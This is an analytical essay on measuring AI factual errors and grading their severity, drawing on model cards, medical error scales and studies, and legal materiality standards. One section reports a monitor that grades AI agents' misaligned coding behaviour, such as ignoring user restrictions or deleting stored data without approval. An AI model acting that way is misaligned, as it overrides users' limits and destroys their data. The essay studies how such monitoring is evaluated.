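Suppose 60 of 100 answers from GPT-5.5 contain an error, and 30 of those repeat the error a user flagged. For GPT-5.6 Sol, suppose the numbers are 58 and 15. The flagged errors have halved, but answers with only other errors have risen from 30 to 43. Some of these new errors might be harmless and others worse than the flagged ones. The measure can't distinguish them, because no user has yet had a chance to flag them.

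With this measure, user-flagged sets are even more biased against the models whose users did the flagging. Suppose one model always gets the year of tarvolin's approval wrong, another always gets its onset time wrong, and the set contains only errors flagged by users of the first. The first model will repeat the flagged error every time and the second never will, although they are equally accurate. OpenAI says the conversations came from users of its "prior models" but does not break them down by model, so readers cannot judge how much this bias affects the comparison. It is also unclear whether OpenAI trains new models on similar conversations. If it does, new models could repeat fewer of the flagged errors without being more accurate on anything else.

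OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures, especially when the model had little time to reason. Users of slower settings therefore probably gain less than the overall description suggests.

### One model, two sets of figures

Comparing absolute error rates from different cards can produce absurd results. According to Aigazine, the GPT-5.2 card gave different error rates for gpt-5-thinking than OpenAI had published four months earlier. The share of false claims had fallen by three quarters, while the share of answers with a major error had risen by half.

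| | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking, August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-thinking, December 2025 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Compared with the August figures, GPT-5.2 made 82% fewer false claims but gave 21% more answers with a major error. Compared with the December figures, it improved by 27% on claims and 21% on answers.

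In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI warned that figures for older models come from their latest versions and "may vary slightly" from those published at launch. A fourfold change is more than slight, so something in the test probably changed too.

In August, a typical answer contained about 7.5 claims, and by the earlier estimate about one error in seven was major. If answers in December still had 7.5 claims, at least 88% of errors must have been major to produce the new figures. If one error in seven was still major, answers must have contained at least 46 claims on average. OpenAI could have used questions that call for longer answers, split answers into more claims, or used a grader that applied the "major" label more freely. A combination of these seems more likely than any one alone.

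Aigazine is a secondary source and could have misread the charts, but its figure for GPT-5.1 matches the one in OpenAI's launch post, which is some evidence that it read them correctly.

OpenAI has warned more strongly about comparing scores for disallowed content, such as instructions for violence. In the August update, it said that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones. The same reasons apply to scores for factual errors, although OpenAI didn't repeat the warning in the section on those errors.

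Relative reductions are safer because OpenAI normally tests both models in the same way, but they can still mislead when different versions of a model share a name. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5. In August, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reduced error rates by roughly 60%, including on user-flagged conversations. The August model was an updated version of Sol, and OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast model being replaced in ChatGPT, rather than the full GPT-5.5. Both claims can be true, but a headline about GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 could be based on either one.

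### Severity grades for actions

OpenAI dropped severity from its measures of factual error, but it grades the severity of other failures. The GPT-5.5 card describes a test in which a monitoring model looks for misaligned behaviour, such as ignoring a user's restrictions, in coding tasks and rates the severity of each case from 0 to 4.

Grading by severity changed the conclusion of that test. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4 in several categories, which would have looked like a decline in a plain count. But nearly all of the misbehaviour was low severity. The rate of level 3 behaviour was 0.01% for both models, and no behaviour reached level 4.

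OpenAI also checked the monitor's grades against its own. It ran the monitor ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that it had labelled as level 3, and the monitor gave a grade of 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. On 63 transcripts that OpenAI considered borderline cases of level 3, the monitor did so only 69% of the time, though it gave at least a 2 in 98.2% of runs. It often graded borderline cases just below the threshold, which shows how much a count can depend on where the threshold falls. This kind of check was missing for GPT-5's major errors.

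In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI defined level 3 as behaviour that a reasonable user would "likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting stored data without approval. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than GPT-5.5, though the rate remained low. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported about 53% fewer flags at level 3 or above than for GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported factual errors in the same documents without grading their severity.

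Actions are easier to grade than claims in one respect, because deleting someone's files harms them no matter who they are. But OpenAI's definition of level 3 also relies on an imagined reasonable user, and OpenAI could write a similar definition for false claims. A check like the one on borderline transcripts would then show how reliable the grades were for debatable cases, such as tarvolin's onset time.

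### Comparing developers

Every gain in the table compares one OpenAI model with another, so the table doesn't show whether OpenAI's models make fewer factual errors than those of Anthropic, Google or xAI. In its launch post for GPT-5.5, OpenAI compared the model with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of coding, office work, mathematics and other skills, but gave no factual error rate for any of the three.

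Comparing the figures developers publish about their own models would not fill this gap. The two sets of results for gpt-5-thinking show how much reported rates can differ even when one company tests one model. Two companies using different questions, graders and definitions could easily report rates several times apart for equally accurate models. For a fair comparison, someone would have to give every model the same questions and grade all the answers the same way.

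Outside evaluators do this, but they often count something else. The Decoder (2026) reported results from BullshitBench, which measures how often a model pushes back on nonsense in a question instead of answering as if it made sense. Claude models ranked highest, while OpenAI's and Google's models tended to accept the nonsense and answer confidently. According to Peter Gostev of the evaluation company Arena.ai, GPT-5.5 pushed back about 45% of the time, roughly the same as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power to reason, did so about 35% of the time.

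This doesn't contradict the improvement OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5, because the two tests measure different failures. If someone asks how tarvolin's magnetic field lowers blood pressure, a model can answer with mostly true claims about the tablet and still leave the reader believing in the magnetic field. A claim-level error rate would count one false claim among many, or none if the model never states the premise outright. BullshitBench would count the whole answer as a failure. But the pushback rate doesn't distinguish between silly premises and dangerous ones.

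## Severity standards in medicine

Hospitals were grading errors by severity long before developers needed to grade chatbot errors. Their scales separate harmless mistakes from dangerous ones, but the main scales describe what happened to a patient. When a developer tests a model on stored questions, no one acts on the answers, so there is no patient outcome to grade.

### Actual harm, potential harm and likelihood

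A common scale for medication errors comes from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, or NCC MERP. In 1996, NCC MERP saw the need for a standard way to categorise these errors, so that hospitals could track them consistently. The current index, from NCC MERP (2022), has nine categories. One false claim about tarvolin could end up in any of them:

| Category | Meaning | Example |
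|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | The chatbot gives the wrong dose, but nobody has acted on it. |
| B | An error that doesn't reach the patient | A doctor copies the dose into a prescription, and a pharmacist corrects it. |
| C, D | An error that reaches the patient without harm | The patient takes 50 mg and is fine (C), or needs monitoring to make sure (D). |
| E, F | Temporary harm | The patient faints and needs treatment (E) or a hospital stay (F). |
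| G | Permanent harm | The patient falls and never walks properly again. |
| H | Intervention needed to sustain life | The patient's heart stops, and doctors restart it. |
| I | Death | The patient dies. |

The category depends as much on luck and the pharmacist as on the claim. This suits a hospital that wants to know how its patients fared, but in a developer's test every wrong dose would be in category A. The letters also rank errors without measuring how much worse one is than another, so H isn't necessarily twice as bad as D. A patient whose heart stops but who recovers fully is in a higher category than one who never walks properly again.

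NCC MERP specifies that an error of omission reaches the patient. If a nurse forgets a tablet, the patient goes without it, and there is no wrong tablet for anyone to intercept. Claim checkers, by contrast, don't detect omissions.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) separates the type of event from the degree of harm. Its event types are incidents, which reach the patient whether or not they do harm; near misses, which do not reach the patient; and unsafe conditions, which make an event more likely. A chatbot that gives wrong doses would be an unsafe condition. Staff record harm on a scale of none, mild, moderate, severe and death.

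A wrong dose that nobody has taken has done no actual harm. Its potential harm is what it could do to someone who relied on it. The harm to expect from a model also depends on several likelihoods:

expected harm = chance of the error × chance that nobody corrects it × chance of harm if nobody does × severity of that harm

Suppose pharmacists would catch the wrong dose of tarvolin 99% of the time and patients only 20% of the time. At the same error rate, patients would miss 80 times as many wrong doses as pharmacists. An error rate measures only the first factor in the formula, and a severity label usually describes only the last.

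### Errors in AI-written medical notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) graded errors by their potential harm. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, nearly all using notes that GPT-4 wrote from consultation transcripts. Fifty doctors checked the notes sentence by sentence. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

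A hallucination was a sentence in the note that the transcript did not support, and an omission was a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that was missing from the note. Either error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
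| Major | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |

A typical note had nine times as many omissions as hallucinations. The omission percentage is only a little over twice the hallucination percentage because the two have different denominators. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, which is true of individual errors, but major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A developer that counted only false statements would have missed 77% of the major errors.

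Asgari and colleagues also combined an error's consequence with its likelihood, using a method adapted from the certification of medical devices. They rated consequence partly by how many people an error affects. A severe injury with quick recovery is "considerable" if it happens to one patient and "major" if it happens to several. The number of people affected matters for chatbots because they can give the same wrong dose to thousands of people.

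Their likelihood bands are less useful. They describe how often an error appears in the notes, not how often it would hurt someone, and the "medium" band runs from 10% to 60%. An error that fell from 14 of 25 notes to 3, a 79% relative reduction, would stay in that band. The lowest band is for errors in fewer than 1% of notes, but 25 notes are too few to show that an error is that rare. Even an error that never appears in them could have a true rate as high as 11%.

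*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of AI-written medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies in which only one analysed the risk to patients. The checklist also gives a range of reported hallucination rates, from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure is the same as Asgari and colleagues'.

### The same notes counted in different ways

Asgari and colleagues published enough counts to recalculate some of their gains. In one series of experiments, they rewrote the prompt for notes that had to fit the fields of an electronic health record. These are the errors in 25 notes before and after:

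| Errors counted | First prompt | Last prompt | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hallucinations | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| All hallucinations and omissions | 195 | 57 | 71% |
| Major hallucinations and omissions | 61 to 65 | 2 | 97% |

The first value in the last row is a range because the paper doesn't report how many of the first prompt's four hallucinations were major. The reduction is 97% at either end of the range. The new prompt almost eliminated the errors that could affect treatment, but a developer that reported only hallucinations would have announced a 25% gain, based on a difference of one sentence.

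The ranking of their two best prompts also changes when omissions are counted. The best free-text prompt produced one major hallucination and the best structured prompt produced two, so the free-text prompt ranks higher on hallucinations alone. But the free-text prompt also produced ten major omissions, while the structured prompt produced none, so the structured prompt ranks higher on total major errors, with two compared to 11. If the errors were independent, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

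These gains are probably somewhat too large, because Asgari and colleagues refined the prompts on the same transcripts they used to measure the improvement. They also worked for Tortus AI and had started from prompts in the company's product.

In another experiment, an extra step made the notes worse. GPT-4 first extracted a list of separate facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. Compared with a structured prompt that skipped this step, total errors about doubled, from 147 to 289, while major errors rose more than two and a half times, from 28 to 72. The extra step therefore looks more harmful when only major errors are counted.

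A mismatch in severity also affects the comparison with human doctors. Asgari and colleagues describe their best results as better than human, citing an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. But they compare those figures, which include errors of any severity, with only the major errors in notes produced by their own prompts. A fairer comparison, counting errors of any severity on both sides, still favours the structured prompt, which produced 0.1 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions per note. When they had clinicians write notes from the transcripts, the clinicians made slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than GPT-4. Whether GPT-4 or the clinicians wrote better notes therefore depends on how much an omission counts.

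### Advice that leaves something out

Omissions can do even more damage in medical advice than in notes, because the person asking may not know what is missing. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 31 models on 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. For each case they listed an average of about 42 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated whether each action was appropriate and how much harm would result from taking or omitting it.

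A model makes an error on this test if it recommends a harmful action or misses an appropriate one. An answer can therefore contain a severe error even if none of its sentences are false. For example, if a patient on tarvolin reports fainting, an answer that accurately explains dizziness but never mentions checking their blood pressure would have a claim-level error rate of zero.

The best model made at least one severe error in about 9% of cases, and the worst in 22%. Omissions made up half of all harmful errors but 77% of severe ones. They also made up 77% of the major errors in Asgari and colleagues' notes, but the tasks are so different that the match is probably a coincidence. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites other figures for the benchmark, covering 20 models and four clinical AI tools. In those figures, up to 24.6% of cases had potential for severe harm, and omissions accounted for more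 than 80% of severe errors.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues included an imaginary model that only ever reassures the patient and recommends no test or treatment. It can't prescribe the wrong drug, so it would come out at or near the top if only harmful recommendations counted. With omissions included, its position depends on the unit:

| | Reassurance only | Worst result from an AI model |
|---|---|---|
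| Severe errors in 100 cases | 29 | 40 |
| Cases with at least one severe error | 29% | 22% |

The imaginary model that offers reassurance makes fewer severe errors in total than the worst AI models, but it makes them in more cases than any AI model does. It averages about one severe error per affected case, while a model with 40 severe errors must average at least 1.8. Wu and colleagues write that the imaginary model produced more potential harm than every AI model, but this is true only when harm is measured by the number of affected cases.

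The ranking of real models also depends on the measure. OpenAI's o3 mini ranked first on "restraint", the share of its recommendations that experts considered appropriate rather than uncertain, but last on "completeness", because it recommended every important action in only 28% of cases. More restrained models tended to be less complete, and safety was highest at intermediate levels of restraint. A prompt that made GPT-5 less restrained made its advice safer. A developer that cut errors by training a model to say less could therefore make the model's medical advice more dangerous.

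Wu and colleagues combine all the errors in a case into a safety score:

case safety = 1 − (mild errors + 5 × moderate errors + 25 × severe errors) ÷ 25, but never below 0

One severe error or five moderate ones reduce the score to zero, and further errors don't change it. Small changes to the weights barely affect which five models rank highest. As with the weights for machine translation, this shows that the ranking is stable, not that a severe error does 25 times as much harm as a mild one.

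These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The best of them already scored 9.7 percentage points higher on safety than ten physicians who worked through a subset of the cases without AI.

The threshold also matters in *IatroBench* (2026), which tests for omissions and scores the harm of each from 0 to 4. In nine scenarios on harm reduction, Llama 4 had the worst average score, 2.2, and GPT-5.2 the second worst, 1.8. But GPT-5.2 scored 3 or more in two scenarios and Llama 4 in only one, so GPT-5.2 comes last if only the most harmful omissions count. GPT-5.2 did much better in the ten scenarios labelled "Golden Hour", a term for the first hour of a medical emergency, where its average of 0.7 was second only to Claude Opus at 0.5. Most of these scores come from a single response, so the order could easily change if someone repeated the test.

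Fewer studies measure hallucinations, omissions and safety side by side. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* did this for stroke treatment, comparing single models with teams of AI agents. The teams reduced the average hallucination rate from 33.6% to 20.6% and the omission rate from 38.5% to 24.5%, relative reductions of 39% and 36%. The average safety score rose by only 8%, from 3.70 to 4.01. Changes in a score and an error rate aren't directly comparable, but a reader who saw only the 39% reduction in hallucinations would probably expect a bigger improvement in safety.

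Researchers who evaluate AI-written radiology reports also separate clinically significant errors from insignificant ones. Missing a tumour and getting the age of a healed rib fracture wrong are each one error, but only the first is likely to change the patient's treatment. Evaluators can compare the AI's report with a radiologist's, so they can count missed findings as easily as invented ones. Omissions are much harder to count when a chatbot answers an open question, because nobody has written down everything a good answer should include.

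### HealthBench

In OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians write criteria for judging the answer to each conversation. They give each criterion a number of points, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should not. A grader model checks which criteria the answer meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum.

An invented set of criteria for the tarvolin question might give 8 points for the correct dose, 5 for the warning about grapefruit juice, 4 for mentioning dizziness and 3 for explaining when to seek help, and deduct 8 for a dangerous dose. The chatbot's original answer earns 9 points and loses 8, so it scores 1 out of 20, or 5%. Correcting the dose raises the score to 85%. Correcting the year of approval changes nothing, because no criterion mentions it. Unlike a count of false claims, the criteria capture both severity and omissions.

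Long answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI now adjusts the scores for length:

adjusted score = score − 2.99 × (characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

The penalty is 2.99 points for the main version of HealthBench, 3.92 for the hard version, 1.47 for the version aimed at clinicians, and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that several physicians agreed on. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. OpenAI estimated the penalties by running several of its own models at different levels of verbosity.

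| | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 1,724 | 1,922 | 1,514 | 1,567 |
| Score before adjustment | 47.9 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 50.7 |
| Adjusted score | 49.6 | 51.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 |

Adjusting for length reverses which update looks bigger. GPT-5.5 Instant gained 3.0 points over its predecessor before adjustment and 1.8 after. GPT-5.6 Sol then gained 1.2 before adjustment and 3.6 after, because its answers were shorter. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Luna also improved on every health test, but its HealthBench score before adjustment was slightly lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's. Some adjustment is reasonable, since users don't want padding, but how large it should be is debatable. A short answer also gets the same bonus whether it left out padding or a warning.

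The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. GPT-5.3 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.2 Instant, which had an adjusted score of 50.6, so more than half of GPT-5.5 Instant's 1.8-point gain over GPT-5.3 Instant only made up for that drop. On the hard version, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 22.9, still below GPT-5.2 Instant's 23.3.

A gain of 1.8 points need not conflict with the 52.5% drop in false claims that OpenAI reported for the same pair of models on high-stakes questions, though it looks small by comparison. The high-stakes questions include legal and financial ones, while HealthBench covers only health. HealthBench's criteria also cover much more than false statements, such as whether the answer includes the right warnings. GPT-5.3 Instant was 50.4 points short of a perfect score. If false claims accounted for only 3.4 of those points, cutting them by 52.5% would produce a gain of about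 1.8.

OpenAI has not published how many points models lose for false claims, so this shows only that the figures are compatible. The August update suggests that other factors affect the score more. If GPT-5.5 Instant still lost 1.6 points for false claims, the roughly 60% reduction OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol would add about one point, but the actual gain was 3.6. On the version for clinicians, the adjusted score rose by 5.5 points in May and 15.6 in August, although the reported reductions in false claims were similar.

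On HealthBench Consensus, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 94.7 and its predecessor scored 94.6. Both models already met nearly all the criteria, so even a large improvement in accuracy could not have raised the score much.

### How well clinicians agree about harm

All of these measures rely on clinicians' judgments of harm, and clinicians often disagree. In *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales*, raters scored nine scenarios with two versions of the AHRQ scale. Agreement beyond chance was 0.51 with the older version and 0.47 with the newer one, though more experienced raters reached 0.58 with the newer one. Many raters had trouble telling moderate harm from mild or severe harm, which is the distinction severity thresholds usually depend on. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, agreement among Korean nurses using the newer version was only 0.21.

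A high rate of agreement can hide this kind of disagreement. *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* reports that family doctors agreed 92.9% of the time on whether a case involved avoidable harm, but their agreement beyond chance was only 0.12. Harm was rare, so chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement. The figures imply that both doctors saw harm in only about one in twelve of the cases where at least one did.

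The doctors also disagreed with the study team, often because they reported harm where the team saw poor care that had not hurt anyone. Clearer instructions about whether to count potential harm or only actual harm could partly resolve this disagreement.

Wu and colleagues report that their physicians agreed on 95.5% of appropriate and inappropriate actions, but three ratings counted as agreement if they fell within three neighbouring points on a nine-point scale. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 correspond to mild, moderate and severe harm from omitting an action, so three physicians could choose three different severities and still count as agreeing. To compensate, Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. A majority rule would have produced at least as many severe errors.

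Hospitals use these scales anyway. Under *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, researchers who study medical errors should state whether they assessed severity, which scale they used and where it came from. OpenAI's GPT-5 card would not meet that standard because "major" has no published definition.

Clinicians are also too slow and expensive to rate every answer from every new model. *No-Harm-Jury* proposes replacing them with a jury of language models that grade harm on seven dimensions, which would make frequent testing much cheaper. But models trained on similar texts may make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among physicians. Clinicians would still need to check a sample of the jury's ratings.

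### When severity depends on the patient

A deeper objection is that harm depends on the reader, and a grader usually knows nothing about the reader. A tenfold dose of tarvolin might make a healthy adult dizzy but kill a frail one.

Medicine usually responds by describing the patient. Wu and colleagues had physicians rate each action for a particular case, with a history and symptoms. More specific scales seem to help as well. In *Prospective assessment of inter-rater reliability of a neonatal adverse event severity scale*, observers graded complications in newborns first with a general scale and then with one designed for newborns. Agreement rose only from 0.66 to 0.69, and training between the two rounds may explain some of the increase. Agreement was 0.80 for complications that had their own severity table in the newborn scale.

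A chatbot developer could do the same by grading each error for a few fixed patients, such as a healthy adult, a pregnant woman and an 80-year-old who takes several other medicines. Getting Tarvolin's year wrong would harm none of them, but getting its dose wrong would be dangerous for at least one. An error in its onset time might be minor for the healthy adult but major for the 80-year-old, who could take extra tablets and faint. The developer would then have to decide whether to count the average severity or the worst.

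## Severity standards in law

Under US securities law, a false or missing statement is "material" if it would matter to a reasonable reader's decision. This test relies on one hypothetical reader, whereas people judging medical errors can describe particular patients when they don't know who the reader is. Lawyers addressing a court face stricter rules and can be punished for a false statement even if it had no effect on the case.

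### What a reasonable person would consider important

The standard definition of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and wanted to acquire the rest in exchange for its own securities. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the statement left out several facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board.

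The lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court found this standard too low and required "a substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. Northway had to show that the fact would have carried real weight in a reasonable shareholder's thinking, but not that it would have changed anyone's vote.

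The Court had a practical reason for the higher bar. If companies were liable for omitting trivial facts, they would protect themselves by overwhelming shareholders with minor details. A chatbot developer that penalised every omission equally would similarly encourage answers full of minor details.

Materiality also depends on what else the reader knows. The Court refused to rule without a trial that the missing fact about the chairman was material, because the statement already disclosed National's 34% stake and its five nominees on a board of ten. Similarly, a wrong dose of tarvolin would matter less if the chatbot also told the patient to follow the dose printed on the box. A claim-level error rate can't reflect this because it scores each claim separately.

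Part of the dispute was about how far the deal price exceeded the market price. Using the prices in the statement, holders of one class of TSC shares could calculate a premium of 27%. The premium fell to 12% using an investment bank's lower value for part of the payment, and was 19% using both that value and share prices from a month earlier. The Court left it to a trial to decide whether the difference between 27% and 19% was material.

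In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court applied the same test to a company's false denials of merger talks. The materiality of an event that may never happen depends on its probability and its size. This is close to the medical idea of expected harm.

Some recent schemes for grading AI answers set a lower threshold. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, propose checking every "consequential" legal claim. For tools aimed at the public, that includes any claim that might lead a reasonable user to act differently. The EBU's journalists used a similar test, looking for inaccuracies that "could" mislead. Both are versions of the "might" test that the Supreme Court rejected, but a low threshold is easier to defend in grading AI because a developer that counts one error too many only reports a slightly worse score, while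 a company that omits a material fact may owe large damages.

### False statements to a court

Model Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association (ABA), on which most states base their rules on honesty towards courts, forbids a lawyer to knowingly "make a false statement of fact or law to a tribunal". According to the ABA's *Candor in Context* (2016), the ban covered only "material" fact or law until 2002, when the ABA removed that word because it believed lawyers should never knowingly make false statements.

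"Material" remains in the second half of the same sentence, which requires a lawyer to correct an earlier "false statement of material fact or law". It is unclear whether "material" also describes "law". If it does, a lawyer can leave a trivial legal mistake uncorrected. Otherwise, the lawyer has to correct every false statement of law, however small.

For statements of fact, at least, the rule applies a severity threshold only to mistakes. A lawyer may not knowingly make even a trivial false statement, but a lawyer who makes a false statement by mistake has to correct it only if it is material.

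Some jurisdictions don't follow the ABA. This table compares the rules published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, which match the ABA's on false statements, with the Michigan Rules of Professional Conduct and the D.C. Bar's *Rule 3.3*.

| | False statements a lawyer may not knowingly make | Duty to correct earlier ones | Unfavourable legal authority a lawyer must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
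| Minnesota | any | if material | controlling and directly against the client |
| Michigan | material ones | if material | controlling and directly against the client |
| Washington, D.C. | any | if material, unless this would reveal protected client information | the same, but only if it would also settle a question in the case |

The last column concerns omissions. A lawyer who cites only true and relevant cases can still break the rule by leaving out a controlling case that the other side has missed, and a count of false claims would not detect the omission.

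vLex's *Lawyers' Duty of Candor and the Problem of False Testimony* explains that knowingly offering false testimony breaks the rules even if the testimony didn't affect the outcome. Its immateriality may reduce or remove the sanction.

A lawyer who copies an invented case from a chatbot usually doesn't know it is false, so the ban on knowing falsehoods may not apply, but the lawyer still has a duty to check. The D.C. Bar's comments on Rule 3.3 allow lawyers to assert something as their own statement only if they know it is true or believe it is true after "a reasonably diligent inquiry". In federal civil cases, Rule 11 also requires a reasonable inquiry before a lawyer signs a filing.

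### The Stanford study of legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of legal AI, used a definition of error designed for law. Between March and May 2024, the researchers compared GPT-4, without search, with three tools that search legal documents before answering: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters.

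They registered their 202 questions in advance, so they could not choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice. Seventy depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it cited a source that did not support a key statement or did not apply. An answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, counts as hallucinated. The same answer with no citation counts as incomplete. Refusals also counted as incomplete, except for some on the false-premise questions.

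| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, with incomplete answers left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 43% for GPT-4. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same hallucination rate as each other, but Lexis+ AI answered most questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI usually gave an incomplete answer. The two differ in the last column, which is calculated from the others.

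Length also affects the comparison. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so Westlaw's had more room for errors. The share of answers with errors was nearly twice as high for Westlaw, but if errors are independent, Westlaw made only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as many per word, depending on how many of the incomplete answers were refusals. The comparison with GPT-4 is also uneven because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have encouraged it to guess.

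A fourth person re-graded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time, or 0.77 after correcting for chance. Agreement was much lower among clinicians rating harm, probably in part because the legal graders didn't have to judge severity. An answer would count as hallucinated whether it named the wrong author of an opinion or stated the opposite of what a court decided.

Magesh and colleagues do discuss severity, though, arguing that a real case cited for the wrong point may be more dangerous than an invented one because it is harder to spot. Westlaw's tool, for example, cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the Court had held, and a lawyer would have to read the decision to notice. In terms of the medical formula, such an error is more likely to go uncorrected.

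The study has sometimes been cited for more than it found. AI's tendency to agree with mistaken users contributed to at most 6% of any legal tool's hallucinated answers, and Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and GPT-4 often corrected false premises. Reasoning errors were far more common, contributing to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers. Yet LLRX cites the study to support its description of the tendency to agree as one of the most dangerous patterns.

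### The vendors' objections

LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, objected in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly than the company did. LexisNexis promised only that its "linked" citations were free of hallucinations, meaning that each link led to a real document. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would meet this standard. Their reply is convincing because a lawyer needs to know what a case decided as well as whether it exists.

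Pfeifer also pointed out that LexisNexis had released a new version in late April 2024, after the tests. The objection is fair, and it now applies to all the study's figures.

Thomson Reuters first objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. The study's original version covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which searches practical guides written by the company's lawyers. In its *AI on Trial*, Thomson Reuters explained that it had not built the tool for researching cases and statutes. The researchers replied that the company had refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool. Once they had access, they added Westlaw's tool to the study and found that it hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

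Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, then wrote for Thomson Reuters that the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests on the kinds of questions customers ask. He suggested that the study included question types the company rarely or never saw. Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions were difficult and that their rates do not estimate errors in everyday use. But the tools hallucinated often even on general research questions, which are what lawyers buy them for. Dahn's post doesn't define accuracy or give the test questions, so the 90% figure is hard to compare with other results.

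### Newer evidence

The evaluation company Vals AI tested newer tools in July 2025. LLRX reports that the legal tools scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT with web search scored 80%, and human lawyers scored 69%. Subtracting these scores from 100% doesn't give a hallucination rate, because an answer that is right overall can still contain a false citation. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters didn't take part, so the results don't show whether the tools in the Stanford study have improved.

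A more recent paper, *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), tests whether models choose "none of these" when no listed ruling is correct. Each of its 5,314 questions gives a passage from a court opinion and asks what the cited case decided. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the right answer with a similar ruling from another case, making "none of these" correct. On those questions, six language models still chose a ruling between 38% and 86% of the time. They were small or inexpensive models with little or no reasoning, including current ones such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, so the strongest models may do better.

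Demir also tested models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, wrongly chose a ruling in 30% of the altered questions. But it chose "none of these" for 26% of the questions that did have a right answer, compared with fewer than 8% for every language model.

To compare the two kinds of error, Demir uses a severity weight:

cost = k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

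The factor k is how much worse it is to cite the wrong case than to make a lawyer do an unnecessary review. Compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best language model on the altered questions, Jev would make about 130 fewer wrong citations on those questions but cause at least 660 more unnecessary reviews on the unaltered ones. On these figures alone, Jev is better only if k is above about 5. Jev may also have avoided some wrong citations on the unaltered questions, which would lower that threshold. Demir tries values of 1, 5 and 10 and knows of no empirical estimate of k for legal research.

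### Five legal errors

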